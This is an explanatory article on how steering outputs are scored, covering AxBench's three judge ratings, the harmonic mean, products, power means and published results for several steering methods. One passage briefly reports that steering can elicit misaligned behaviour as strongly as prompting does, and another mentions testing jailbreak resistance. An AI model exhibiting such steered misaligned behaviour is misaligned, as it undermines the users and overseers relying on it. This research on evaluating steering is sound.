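# Combining concept, fluency and relevance scores into one steering score

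## What the three scores measure and why they are combined

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering its internal activations while it generates text, usually by adding a vector to them. Researchers mostly use it to make a model express a chosen concept, such as a topic, a tone or a personality trait. Prompting and fine-tuning can do this too, so papers on steering tend to compare all three methods, which requires a way to score the outputs. A widely copied scheme comes from Stanford NLP's *AxBench*, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues released in January 2025. A second language model acts as judge and rates each output on whether the concept appears, whether the text still relates to the instruction, and whether it reads fluently. A formula then combines the three ratings into one score. More than one formula can be used, and they differ in how harshly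 they penalise an output that is only fairly good.

### Three ways to put a concept into an answer

The best-known case of steering is Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that was online for 24 hours in May 2024. It mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in most of its replies, whether or not the bridge was relevant. When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Willison's blog post, also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, quotes its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, in which the cook wipes away any fog and pours the chocolate "over the bridge/brick combination".

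Each of the three families of method could produce a pretzel recipe that mentions a bridge. Prompting puts an instruction before the user's question, such as "when answering, always mention golden gate bridge" (Wu, 2025, *On representation steering*). Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further, for example on answers that mention the bridge. Variants such as LoRA need fewer computing resources because they train only a small set of added parameters.

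Activation steering changes a model's activations without adding text or changing the weights. Its simplest form replaces the activation *h* at some layer with *h* + α*w*, where *w* is a vector that represents the concept and α is the steering strength. One way to get *w* is to average the model's activations over texts about the bridge and subtract the average over other texts. Another is to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of features, and look for a feature that responds to the bridge. Anthropic found a feature that responded to both mentions and pictures of the bridge, and increased its activation.

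Steering is attractive largely because its strength, α, can be adjusted continuously. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that prompting has no explicit mechanism for continuously adjusting how strongly a behaviour shows, and that fine-tuning needs extra training. But adjustable strength also makes steering harder to evaluate than a given prompt, which yields one set of outputs. A steering vector yields a different set at every strength, and some of those sets are far worse than others.

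### What each judge receives

The judge rates each output in three separate calls, returning 0, 1 or 2 each time. It reads different material in each call. The wording of the levels below follows the judge prompts and definitions in Yang and colleagues and in *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025), a replication of Anthropic's demo with an open model. Both sources closely follow AxBench.

| Score | The judge receives | 0 | 1 | 2 |
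|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | the text and the concept | concept absent | present, but minimal or awkward | fully and naturally worked in |
| Relevance (AxBench's "instruct score") | the text and the instruction | unrelated to the instruction | minimally or indirectly related | clearly and directly related |
| Fluency | the text only | not fluent | somewhat fluent, with noticeable errors or awkward phrasing | fluent, with minor issues at most |

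The concept judge does not see the user's request, so a bridge in a pretzel recipe can earn the same 2 as a bridge in an answer about sightseeing in San Francisco. This seems right for steering, which is often meant to insert a concept where nobody asked for it, but people do not score that way by default. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate outputs on AxBench's scale and showed them the instruction before the concept. They had to clarify that "natural" integration refers to how well the concept fits into the sentences, not whether it suits the question. Without this clarification, raters systematically marked down the out-of-place insertions that steering is meant to produce.

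The concept judge is given only the text, so a model can also earn concept points by accident. Some AxBench concepts, such as punctuation marks or prepositions, appear in almost any text. This is probably why the three unsteered models that Xenos and colleagues tested still averaged about 0.16 out of 2 on the combined score.

Fluency is the narrowest of the three scores. The judge must ignore whether the text answers the prompt, so a fluent essay on the wrong subject should get full marks. Researchers still have had to decide what counts as a defect. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) uses a rewritten version of AxBench's rubrics. This version gives a 0 only to "genuinely broken" text and doesn't penalize responses that stop mid-sentence, because the experimenters cut every response off at a fixed length.

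The relevance score rates whether the output relates to the instruction, not whether it answers it correctly. A pretzel recipe with the wrong quantities is still relevant to a request for a pretzel recipe. All three scores can therefore miss side effects, which are unintended changes from steering. For this reason, Yang and colleagues use separate tests to measure knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. They describe AxBench's coverage of side effects as limited to instruction following and fluency.

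### Why no single score is enough

Louapre steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, towards the Eiffel Tower and measured the three scores on 50 prompts at each strength. At low strengths the model behaved as if it had not been steered, with a concept score of 0, relevance close to 2, and fluency only slightly lower. Choosing the strength by fluency or relevance would therefore have selected a model that never mentioned the tower. Near a strength of about half the typical size of the activations at the steered layer, the concept score rose and the other two dropped abruptly. At higher strengths the model produced strings such as "E E E E E", and fluency and relevance fell to zero.

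Maximising the concept score cannot be relied on to rule out gibberish, even though that score also fell at those extreme strengths. Louapre's concept prompt, which is very similar to AxBench's, tells the judge to look only for the concept, "without regard for grammar or logical coherence", so a text that keeps repeating the name of the tower can satisfy it. The clearest reason for a separate fluency score is that the concept judge is told to ignore the damage that strong steering does. The concept score can also peak right where the damage begins. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) steered models that write text and draw images. In text, the concept appeared most often at about 0.4 of the strength range, and fluency collapsed just beyond that point. In images, quality declined gently over the whole range while the concept rate kept rising.

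Relying on the concept score would also make steering look better relative to prompting than it is. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) covers five categories of behaviour. For personality traits and misaligned behaviour, steering matched or beat prompting on how strongly the trait appeared, though it did much worse at imitating public figures. But over all trials, steering had an average relevance of 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompting baselines, and an average coherence of 49.3, compared with roughly 88.

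Relevance needs its own score because a text can be fluent and express the concept without addressing the user's instruction. In an example from Xenos and colleagues, the instruction was a muddled arithmetic problem about a company's quarterly profits, and the concept was accountability and the consequences of actions. They steered Qwen3-8B in several ways, three of which appear here. CAA adds a difference of averages, as described above. Linear-AcT rescales and shifts the activations so that they resemble those of texts with the concept. CCS, their own method, first removes from the vector whatever the target concept shares with other concepts.

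| Steering method | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 0 | 2 | 2 | An ordinary discussion of the percentages |
| Linear-AcT | 1 | 0 | 2 | General remarks on responsibility in society, with no mention of profits |
| CCS | 1 | 2 | 2 | A discussion of the percentages as a measure of each quarter's "accountability" |

The CAA output ties for first on both relevance and fluency but contains nothing of the concept. The Linear-AcT output contains the concept and reads well, but is useless to the person with the arithmetic problem. Only the CCS output has at least some concept, fluency and relevance. The relevance score is lenient, since the judge gave the CCS output full marks even though it turned shares of profit into a matter of accountability.

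### Why researchers want one number

Some researchers report the three scores side by side, but at least three tasks need a single number.

The first reason to combine the scores is to rank methods. One method dominates another if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one, and in that case the ranking needs no formula. Steering methods seldom dominate one another. When Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate 296 outputs, CCS did better on concept but worse on fluency and relevance. Whether it is the better method overall depends on how much the gain in concept is worth relative to those losses. Any combined score assumes some such trade-off, even if its users haven't thought about it.

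Choosing a steering strength raises the same question more urgently, because the experimenter must choose one before comparing methods. For each method, Yang and colleagues pick the strength with the highest average combined score. The combined score is therefore used to select the outputs that represent a method, and may then be used to grade them.

A plain average of the three scores is a poor selection rule because it ranks the unsteered model above the model steered at the strength Louapre eventually chose. At that strength, the model scored about 0.75 on concept, 1.5 on relevance and 1.0 on fluency, an average of 1.08. The unsteered model scored 0, 2 and nearly 2, an average of about 1.33. Part of the problem is that relevance and fluency rise and fall together (Louapre measured a correlation of 0.8 between them) and both tend to fall as the concept score rises, so a plain average in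 effect counts text quality twice and the concept only once.

Leaderboards also use combined scores. Stanford NLP's public leaderboard for AxBench gives each method one combined score per setting and an average across settings. There are four settings (two sizes of Google's Gemma model, two layers each). The table is easy to read, but the averages can mislead when a method lacks results in some settings. HyperSteer, which uses an auxiliary network to generate a steering vector from a description of the concept, ranks first with an average of 0.917, ahead of prompting with 0.894. But HyperSteer has results in only two settings, while prompting has them in all four. On the two settings they share, prompting averages 0.903, so HyperSteer's lead shrinks from 0.023 to 0.014.

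### The possible rules, partial failures and zeros

The harmonic mean, which AxBench uses, is a kind of average that low scores pull down sharply. A product multiplies the scores, so a low score on one criterion reduces the credit for the others. A minimum rule uses only each output's lowest score. A joint success rate is the share of all outputs that reach a set threshold on every criterion. A quality gate sets a minimum level of fluency or relevance and compares concept scores only among the methods or settings that reach it. One can also report the three scores separately.

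Researchers have not settled on one way to combine the scores, and a single paper may use several. Xenos and colleagues use the harmonic mean on AxBench, a product on a test of truthful and informative answers, and a cutoff of 85 out of 100 for personality traits and emotions. They also plot concept against the lower of fluency and relevance, and for long conversations they count the replies that pass on both concept and fluency.

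The combining rules are easier to compare if flawed outputs are divided into outright failures, which score 0 on at least one criterion, and partial failures, which score below full marks on at least one criterion but have no zeros. For outright failures, many researchers follow what may be called the zero rule, under which a zero on any criterion makes the combined score zero, however good the other two are. A product or a minimum gives this result automatically. The harmonic mean needs the rule stated separately because its formula divides by each score, and Yang and colleagues do state it. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* calls it a "zero gate". *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) applies it only to concept and fluency, since its models continued neutral sentence openings and had no instruction to follow.

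The zero rule gives the unsteered model a combined score of zero because its output lacks the concept. But the rule also hides how an output failed. The CAA and Linear-AcT outputs in the table above both score zero, as would a page of gibberish, although they went wrong in quite different ways. Louapre ran into this problem when searching automatically for good steering strengths, because wherever the combined score was zero, it didn't indicate which direction to try. Louapre therefore added a small penalty, used only at zero, based on how repetitive the text was and how improbable it was under the unsteered model.

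Three scores with three levels each give 27 possible combinations. Nineteen contain a zero, and one is a perfect 2, 2, 2. The harmonic mean, the product and the minimum give the same result for each of these twenty once they are put on the same scale. For a single output, the three rules can therefore differ only on the other seven combinations, which are all partial failures. The CCS answer about quarterly profits, which scored 1, 2 and 2, is one of them. The minimum gives it the same score as an answer with 1 on everything, while the harmonic mean and the product both score it higher.

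## The harmonic mean, used by AxBench

Many papers that give steering a single score copy the rule that Stanford NLP chose for AxBench, which is the harmonic mean of the concept, relevance and fluency scores. They use it so that a high score on one criterion doesn't hide a low score on another. Stanford NLP's brief justification is that the combined score "heavily penalises poor performance on any of these three subscores". Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, steered a model's feedback on programming exercises towards different levels of thinking, from remembering facts to creating something new. They regard AxBench's score as a stricter test than asking a judge which level the feedback belongs to, because it heavily penalises a method that forces the concept in and makes the text less coherent.

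### The formula and its sensitivity to each score

With *c*, *r* and *f* for the concept, relevance and fluency scores, the combined score is

H = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*r* + 1/*f*),

and H = 0 if any of the three is zero. The zero rule is less arbitrary than it looks. As one score approaches zero, its reciprocal grows without limit and H approaches zero too, so the rule supplies the one value that avoids a sudden jump.

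H runs from 0 to 2, like the ratings. It equals the three scores when they are all the same, and is pulled towards the lowest when they differ. H is never more than three times the lowest score, which limits how much high scores can make up for a low one.

The sensitivity of H to each score follows from the formula. Let S be the sum of the three reciprocals, so that H = 3/S. A small increase in one score *s* lowers S at the rate 1/*s*², and lowering S raises H at the rate 3/S². Multiplying the two rates gives 3/(S²*s*²). Since S = 3/H, this simplifies to

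∂H/∂*s* = H² / (3*s*²).

*H* is the same for all three criteria, so its sensitivity to each score *s* is proportional to 1/*s*² and is highest for the lowest score. If one score is half another, a small improvement to it raises *H* four times as much as the same improvement to the other. If all three scores are equal, the sensitivity to each is one third, as in a plain average.

Real scores can be uneven enough for this to matter. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) prompted Gemma-2-2B to express AxBench concepts and measured averages of 0.74 for concept, 1.77 for relevance and 1.06 for fluency, for a combined score of 1.05. At these scores, a small gain in concept raises the combined score nearly six times as much as an equal gain in relevance. Another method could score 0.1 higher on concept and 0.39 lower on relevance and still get the same combined score.

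A judge scores a single output in whole points, so H can take only five values: 0, 1 (for three 1s), 1.2 (two 1s and a 2), 1.5 (one 1 and two 2s) and 2. Most of the gain comes from raising a score from 0 to 1. For an output with full marks on relevance and fluency, the first concept point adds 1.5 and the second adds only 0.5. The heavy penalty that the rule's users describe therefore falls mainly on outputs with a score of 0, while an output with one 1 and two 2s still gets three quarters of the maximum.

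It also means that a single lenient or strict rating can decide a comparison. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the user asks how to look after a wooden table and the target concept is numbers and their formatting. The steered answer numbers its care steps and quotes a humidity range. It scores 2 on concept, 2 on relevance and 1 on fluency, for a combined score of 1.5. The prompted answer compares a clean table to a number with "precise digits". The judge gave it a 0 for concept, so its combined score is 0. But a concept score of 1 is meant for a concept that is present in a minimal or awkward way, which fairly describes this comparison. A 1 would have raised the combined score to 1.2.

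It is unclear how reliable the judge is on such calls. Yang and colleagues describe AxBench's check against human raters, in which five people each scored 30 steered outputs. The correlation between different people's ratings was 0.57, and the correlation between the judge's ratings and theirs was 0.58. The judge therefore agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another, but it can still differ from them a good deal on individual outputs. Averaging over hundreds of concepts should even out random errors, but it won't remove a systematic bias, such as giving no credit for analogies.

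### AxBench's design and its January 2025 results

AxBench has four settings, which are two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 9 billion. For each setting, Stanford NLP drew 500 concepts from the labels of a public collection of sparse autoencoders and had another language model write training examples. The Gemma model then answered 10 instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a standard set of user requests. Each answer was limited to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words).

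AxBench tested each steering method at 14 strengths. For each concept, it used five of the instructions to choose the strength with the best combined score and the other five to measure the result at that strength. The split matters because the best of 14 noisy averages tends to overstate how well the method works at that strength. Prompting and fine-tuning have no strength to choose, so AxBench scored them directly on the evaluation instructions. For prompting, a language model wrote a separate steering prompt for each concept.

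The table gives the mean combined scores for five of the methods. LoReFT trains small edits to the activations, though AxBench counts it as fine-tuning. ReFT-r1, which Stanford NLP introduced in the AxBench paper, learns one direction that both detects a concept and steers towards it. DiffMean is the difference of averages described earlier.

| Setting | Prompting | LoReFT | ReFT-r1 | DiffMean | Sparse autoencoders |
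|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.701 | 0.633 | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.509 | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.777 | 0.630 | 0.322 | 0.191 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.764 | 0.401 | 0.158 | 0.140 |
| Mean | 0.894 | 0.741 | 0.543 | 0.239 | 0.165 |

Prompting leads overall because of its scores on the larger model. On Gemma-2-2B, it was level with LoReFT, and ReFT-r1 was not far behind at layer 10. On Gemma-2-9B, the prompting score was about 50% higher than on Gemma-2-2B, while the other methods' scores changed much less or fell.

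An output's H is 0 if it scores zero on any criterion and between 1 and 2 otherwise, so the share of outputs without a zero lies between half the mean H and the mean itself. That share is between 12% and 24% for DiffMean, between 8% and 17% for sparse autoencoders, and between 45% and 89% for prompting. At least three quarters of DiffMean's outputs therefore scored zero on at least one criterion.

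The low score for sparse autoencoders may be partly due to bad feature descriptions. AxBench took both the concepts and the matching features from automatically written descriptions, which often refer to particular words rather than broader ideas. If a description is wrong, steering with the feature cannot produce the concept the judge scores.

### The ranking since January 2025

Three later methods have beaten AxBench's prompting score at layer 20 of both models. The table also gives results on concepts left out of a method's training, except for methods that must be trained separately for each concept.

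| Method | 2B, trained concepts | 9B, trained concepts | 2B, new concepts | 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 | 1.015 | 1.113 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 | – | – |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.762 | 1.091 |

HyperSteer is at the top of the public leaderboard. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained its vector-generating network on about 16,000 concepts. It scored less than 0.02 above prompting on concepts from its training data and well below it on new ones. They reasonably describe it as on par with prompting.

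A-PSR followed in May 2026. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) observed that a steering prompt also changes a model's activations, strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They measured these changes and trained an intervention at every layer to reproduce them. They reused AxBench's set-up and evaluation script, so their scores are comparable with the original ones. The gain over prompting comes from the concept score, and on the 2B model relevance drops noticeably. This is a good trade under the harmonic mean if concept is the weakest criterion, as it was for prompting in Jafari and colleagues' measurements.

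Heyman and Vandeputte also show how much the 2025 scores depended on how researchers obtained their vectors. On Gemma-2-9B, DiffMean scored 0.322, while a vector trained to imitate prompting scored 0.903, even though both methods use a single constant vector at one layer. On the 2B model, the improvement was smaller, from 0.178 to 0.311.

FLAS, which Jin and colleagues published in the same month, has the highest scores in the table. It moves the activations in three small steps instead of adding one vector, and the direction of each step depends on the concept's description, the token and the current activations. It uses one fixed strength for all concepts, although AxBench allows tuning the strength for each concept.

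However, the comparison with prompting is looser than the table suggests. Jin and colleagues copied the prompting scores from earlier papers, which used 500 concepts. They tested FLAS on 100 concepts and let it write up to 256 tokens, twice AxBench's limit. A longer answer gives the concept more chances to appear, but also leaves more room for errors in the text. They estimate that, for the 2B model, the mean over a sample of 100 concepts can differ from the true mean by about 0.04. FLAS's lead of roughly 0.25 on new concepts with that model is far too large to be sampling error, but its lead of 0.022 on the 9B model could be.

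MetaSteer, from September 2026, cannot be placed in this ranking. Jafari and colleagues report 1.51 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.52 on Gemma-2-9B, against 1.05 and 1.24 for prompting, which they ran themselves. Their totals match those from averaging each criterion first and then combining the averages. AxBench combines the scores of each output first and then averages the results, which gives lower numbers for the same outputs. On their own scale, MetaSteer beats prompting on all six models they tested. But their remark that HyperSteer's published score falls below their prompting baseline compares numbers from two scales. MetaSteer also makes low-rank changes to the model's weights, so it is closer to fine-tuning than to adding a vector.

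### How the rule has spread

Other researchers have adopted the formula, often with a different judge or a different way of choosing the strength. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reassessment of sparse autoencoders, stays closest to the original. It applies the formula to each output and then takes an ordinary mean over the dataset. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) also applies the formula to each example, but it tries six strengths and reports the best average. Unlike AxBench, it doesn't choose the strength on separate instructions, so chance can raise its scores a little.

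*From Stories to Features* (2026) also reports how much higher H is than for a matched unsteered response, which is a useful correction for concepts that appear without steering. It plots the three components separately, and the plots show the familiar trade-off between concept score and text quality as steering strength rises.

The component scores are useful even when two methods have similar combined scores. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares LoRA with a trained module called a shift adapter on 500 AxBench concepts, and the shift adapter comes within 6% of LoRA's combined score. Its concept score is 0.018 lower (0.965 against 0.983) and its fluency 0.02 lower, but its relevance is 0.09 lower. The relevance gap might matter more than the combined score suggests to someone who cares mainly about answering the user's question.

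In Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas's experiment on programming feedback, the combined score also depended on how closely each target matched the model's usual output. Their method had the best score on five of the six levels of thinking. It scored 1.399 for feedback that evaluates the student's work, which the model already tended to write. For feedback that only asks the student to remember facts, no method reached 0.51, because the model tends to elaborate.

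The number of criteria can also vary. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for steering a model to answer in a chosen language, with 70 parallel questions in each of 32 languages. As Jafari and colleagues describe it, it uses a harmonic mean of two criteria, whether the answer is in the target language and whether it is relevant. It has no separate fluency score. The formula becomes 2 / (1/*l* + 1/*r*), where *l* is the language score. On Gemma-2-2B, MetaSteer's scores of 94.23 for language and 78.71 for relevance combine to 85.78 out of 100. A plain average would be 86.47, so the choice of mean makes little difference when both scores are high.

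### MAxBench's fourth criterion

*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule by adding a diversity score. It studies concepts with many possible values, such as animals, countries and days of the week. It adds this score because a method that steers towards animals by mentioning a dog every time could earn full marks for concept, even though it captures only a small part of the concept.

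To compute it, a language model lists every animal mentioned across all the outputs and sorts the animals into categories such as mammals and birds. The researchers then calculate the entropy of both lists, a measure that is low when a few entries dominate and high when the mentions are evenly spread. They scale each entropy to run from 0 to 1 and add the two, which puts diversity on the same scale of 0 to 2 as the other scores. The MAxBench score is the harmonic mean of all four:

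H₄ = 4 / (1/*c* + 1/*r* + 1/*f* + 1/*d*).

On Gemma-3-1B, the smallest of the four models, the fourth criterion reverses the ranking of prompting and DiffMean-r1, the single-vector version of DiffMean.

| Method | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Diversity | Three-part score | Four-part score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.67 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| DiffMean-r1 | 0.63 | 1.42 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 0.41 | 1.04 |

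Prompting dominates on the original three criteria but scores lower than the other method overall once diversity is included. The two combined columns are on different scales. Diversity is a property of a whole set of outputs, so the four-part score has to combine averages, while the three-part score appears to combine each output's ratings before averaging. This explains why both methods seem to improve when diversity is added.

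Computing both scores from the averages in the table removes that difference. Prompting then leads by 1.15 to 0.99 on three criteria and by only 1.08 to 1.07 on four, so adding diversity alone removes nearly all of its lead. The reversal in the published scores is small compared with their standard deviations (0.32 for prompting and 0.16 for DiffMean-r1). Appapogu and colleagues also found that prompting did better than the other methods on larger models, so the result for the smallest model should not be generalized.

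### Equal weights and added criteria

One objection to the harmonic mean is that its equal weights are a choice. The wish to penalise low scores does not settle how much concept should matter relative to fluency. A weighted version is just as easy to write:

H = 1 / (*w*₁/*c* + *w*₂/*r* + *w*₃/*f*),

where the weights add up to 1. The sensitivity to a score *s* with weight *w* is then *w*H²/*s*², which gives the earlier result when *w* is one third.

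Two pretzel recipes could both be fully relevant, but one is fluent and mentions the Golden Gate Bridge awkwardly, while the other works the bridge in well but reads clumsily. AxBench's formula gives both 1.5. If concept has half the weight and the other two criteria a quarter each, the fluent recipe scores 1.33 and the clumsy one 1.6. Giving half the weight to fluency instead reverses the order. A company that wants a chatbot with a faint brand personality and a researcher who wants to know whether a vector captures a concept could reasonably choose different weights.

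Because the criteria overlap, equal weights in the formula may also not give them equal influence. In Louapre's experiment, the relevance and fluency scores are correlated, and they are two of the three scores in this formula, as they are in a plain average. In MAxBench, diversity is somewhat correlated with the concept score, which shifts the balance toward the concept score instead. Still, because everyone knows equal weights in advance, researchers cannot pick the weights that favour their own method.

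A related objection is that adding a criterion changes how much each of the others affects the score. With *n* criteria, the sensitivity becomes H²/(*ns*²), and H also changes. For prompting in the MAxBench table, again using averages, a small gain in concept raises the three-part score by 0.99 times its size and the four-part score by 0.65 times its size. The effects of small gains in relevance and fluency shrink by the same proportion, about a third. The effects of the original criteria relative to each other stay the same, because they depend only on those criteria's own scores.

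For DiffMean-r1, which has higher diversity, a gain in concept counts for only about an eighth less. The effect of a new criterion therefore varies by method. Researchers who add one need to recompute every baseline, because a score can rise even when the text stays the same. For example, an output with scores of 1, 2 and 2 goes from 1.5 to 1.6 when a fourth score of 2 is added.

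## Products and minimum rules

Products and minimum rules penalise partial failures more heavily than the harmonic mean does. Both are easiest to write with scores from 0 to 1, so AxBench's ratings of 0, 1 and 2 become 0, 0.5 and 1.

### Multiplying the scores

The product is

P = *c* × *r* × *f*.

The argument for multiplying the scores is that a steered response should have the concept, relevance and fluency all at once, and multiplication works like a logical "and". The match is exact when each score is either 1 for yes or 0 for no. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) uses two yes-or-no judgments for each response: whether it shows the target behaviour and whether it is coherent. Their product is 1 only if both are yes, so the average product over all responses is the share that pass both. If the aim is to remove a behaviour, the first factor becomes 1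 minus the behaviour judgment.

When scores are graded, a product compounds losses across criteria. An answer with half marks on one criterion and full marks on the other two scores 0.5. Half marks on two criteria give 0.25, and half marks on all three give 0.125, whereas the harmonic mean of three half marks is 0.5.

The product's sensitivity to a score *s* is

∂P/∂*s* = P/*s*,

so the lowest score still matters most, but less so than under the harmonic mean, where sensitivity goes with 1/*s*². Put differently, a 10% rise in any score raises the product by 10%. This makes the ranking robust to one kind of judging error. If a judge marks everyone's fluency a fifth too low, every product falls by a fifth and the order of the methods stays the same.

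Researchers in style transfer (rewriting a sentence in another style without changing its meaning) faced the same problem before steering researchers did. In *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) multiplied each sentence's scores for style accuracy, similarity of meaning and fluency, then averaged the products across sentences. Accuracy and fluency were yes-or-no judgments and similarity was graded, so a sentence kept its similarity score if it passed the other two tests and scored zero otherwise.

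Their results also show that multiplying scores compounds the judges' mistakes. Human-written rewrites in the Shakespeare test had full marks for similarity, but the automatic classifiers accepted only 90.4% of them for style and 79.1% for fluency, and their combined score was 70.5 out of 100. Readers therefore need a reference point, such as the score of good human text, to tell whether a product is high or low.

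Multiplying scores can also penalise the same failure twice. The product would be the probability of passing all three criteria if the scores were independent probabilities of passing each one, but relevance and fluency tend to fail together, as they did in Louapre's Eiffel Tower experiment. Suppose strong steering turns half of a model's answers into gibberish and leaves the rest intact. Average relevance and average fluency are then both 0.5, and their product is 0.25, although half the answers are fine on both. Multiplying each answer's scores before averaging avoids this error, but it still penalises a somewhat garbled answer twice if the garbling lowers both ratings.

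### The geometric mean and the power-mean family

The geometric mean of three scores is the cube root of their product:

G = (*c* × *r* × *f*)^(1/3).

Taking a cube root never changes which of two numbers is larger, so G and P always rank single outputs the same way. But it does change the gaps between scores. An output with half marks on concept, fluency and relevance scores 0.5 under G and 0.125 under P.

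These distances matter when a researcher averages over outputs. Suppose one method writes a flawless pretzel recipe that includes the Golden Gate Bridge, but leaves the bridge out of its next recipe. Another method mentions the bridge awkwardly in both recipes, in slightly clumsy prose, so each recipe scores 0.5 for concept, 0.5 for fluency and 1 for relevance. The first method's products are 1 and 0, which average 0.5, while the second's are both 0.25. The geometric means are also 1 and 0 for the first method, but 0.63 for both of the second method's recipes. Averaging products therefore favours the method that is sometimes perfect, while averaging geometric means favours the one that is consistently passable.

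The geometric mean belongs to a family called power means, in which a single exponent *p* sets how much low scores count:

M = ((*c*^*p* + *r*^*p* + *f*^*p*) / 3)^(1/*p*).

An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary average and −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula breaks down at exactly 0, but its value approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, M approaches the lowest of the three scores. Unless all three scores are equal, lowering the exponent lowers the result. For scores above zero, the sensitivity to any score *s* is

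∂M/∂*s* = (1/3) × (M/*s*)^(1−*p*),

which contains the earlier result for the harmonic mean as the case *p* = −1.

| Exponent | Mean | Effect of a small gain on the lowest score, if it is half of another score | Result for scores of 1, 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | arithmetic | the same as for the other score | 0.67 |
| 0 | geometric | 2 times as large | 0 |
| −1 | harmonic | 4 times as large | 0 |
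| minus infinity | minimum | only the lowest score has any effect | 0 |

A zero on any criterion makes the combined score zero only if the exponent is 0 or below. With an exponent of one half, for example, an output with scores of 1, 1 and 0 still gets 0.44. Choosing an exponent therefore means deciding whether a complete failure on one criterion should reduce the combined score to zero, and how much a partial failure should lower it.

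Steering researchers have used different power means. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) takes the arithmetic mean of a concept score and a coherence score, each from 0 to 100, where coherence also covers whether the response stays on task. It uses this mean as the target when searching for good steering settings, even though the mean has the weakness of plain averages described earlier and gives 50 to a perfectly coherent answer with no trace of the concept. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* halves the concept and fluency ratings, then takes their harmonic mean. Halving both ratings halves any power mean of them, so it doesn't affect comparisons between settings.

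The raw product does not belong to this family of means. A mean lies between the lowest and the highest score, but a product of scores between 0 and 1 is never above the lowest and is usually below it. Three scores of 0.8 have a mean of 0.8 under every exponent, but their product is 0.51. Adding a fourth score of 0.8 leaves the mean unchanged and lowers the product to 0.41. Products of two scores are therefore comparable with products of three only after taking the square root of the two-score products and the cube root of the three-score products.

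A product makes it easier to see how adding a criterion changes the comparison between two methods, because the ratio of their products is multiplied by the ratio of their scores on the new criterion. In the MAxBench averages for the smallest model, prompting's product on the original three criteria is 1.86 times that of the single-vector method DiffMean-r1. Prompting scores 0.90 on diversity and DiffMean-r1 scores 1.42, so adding diversity lowers the ratio to 1.18. Prompting stays clearly ahead, whereas the harmonic mean of the same four averages puts the two methods almost level.

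### Truthfulness times informativeness

Steering researchers have multiplied scores since at least 2023, mostly on *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, which some people answer wrongly, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model can get a perfect truthfulness score by answering "No comment" every time. They therefore also judged whether each answer was informative. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative.

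Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used the product of the two scores as their main measure because it prevents a model from doing well by declining to comment. This product is different from the share of answers that pass both tests. For the GPT-3 model above, the product would be about 37%, while the share is 21%. Their steering method, ITI, shifts the output of selected attention heads, which are components of each layer, towards directions associated with true answers. They compared it with fine-tuning and with few-shot prompting, which puts example questions and answers before the real question. The last column below is the product divided by the truthfulness score.

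| Method on LLaMA-7B | Truthful (%) | Product (%) | Implied informativeness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 31.6 | 30.5 | 97 |
| Fine-tuning | 47.1 | 36.1 | 77 |
| ITI | 49.1 | 43.5 | 89 |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5 | 49.5 | 100 |
| Few-shot prompting with ITI | 53.5 | 51.4 | 96 |

Fine-tuning, steering and prompting score within 2.4 points of one another on truthfulness alone. On the product, their scores span more than 13 points, with prompting first and fine-tuning last, because some of the truthfulness gained through fine-tuning and steering came with less informative answers. Combining prompting and steering scored best on both measures.

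Still, when a model starts out as untruthful as this one, the product penalizes lost informativeness fairly lightly. The unsteered model could lose ten points of informativeness and keep the same product by gaining less than four points of truthfulness. Li and colleagues found that the product first rises and then falls as steering strength increases, so it does identify a best strength. But they thought the right strength depends on the user, and that someone very worried about false answers should steer harder, while someone who also needs helpful answers should steer less.

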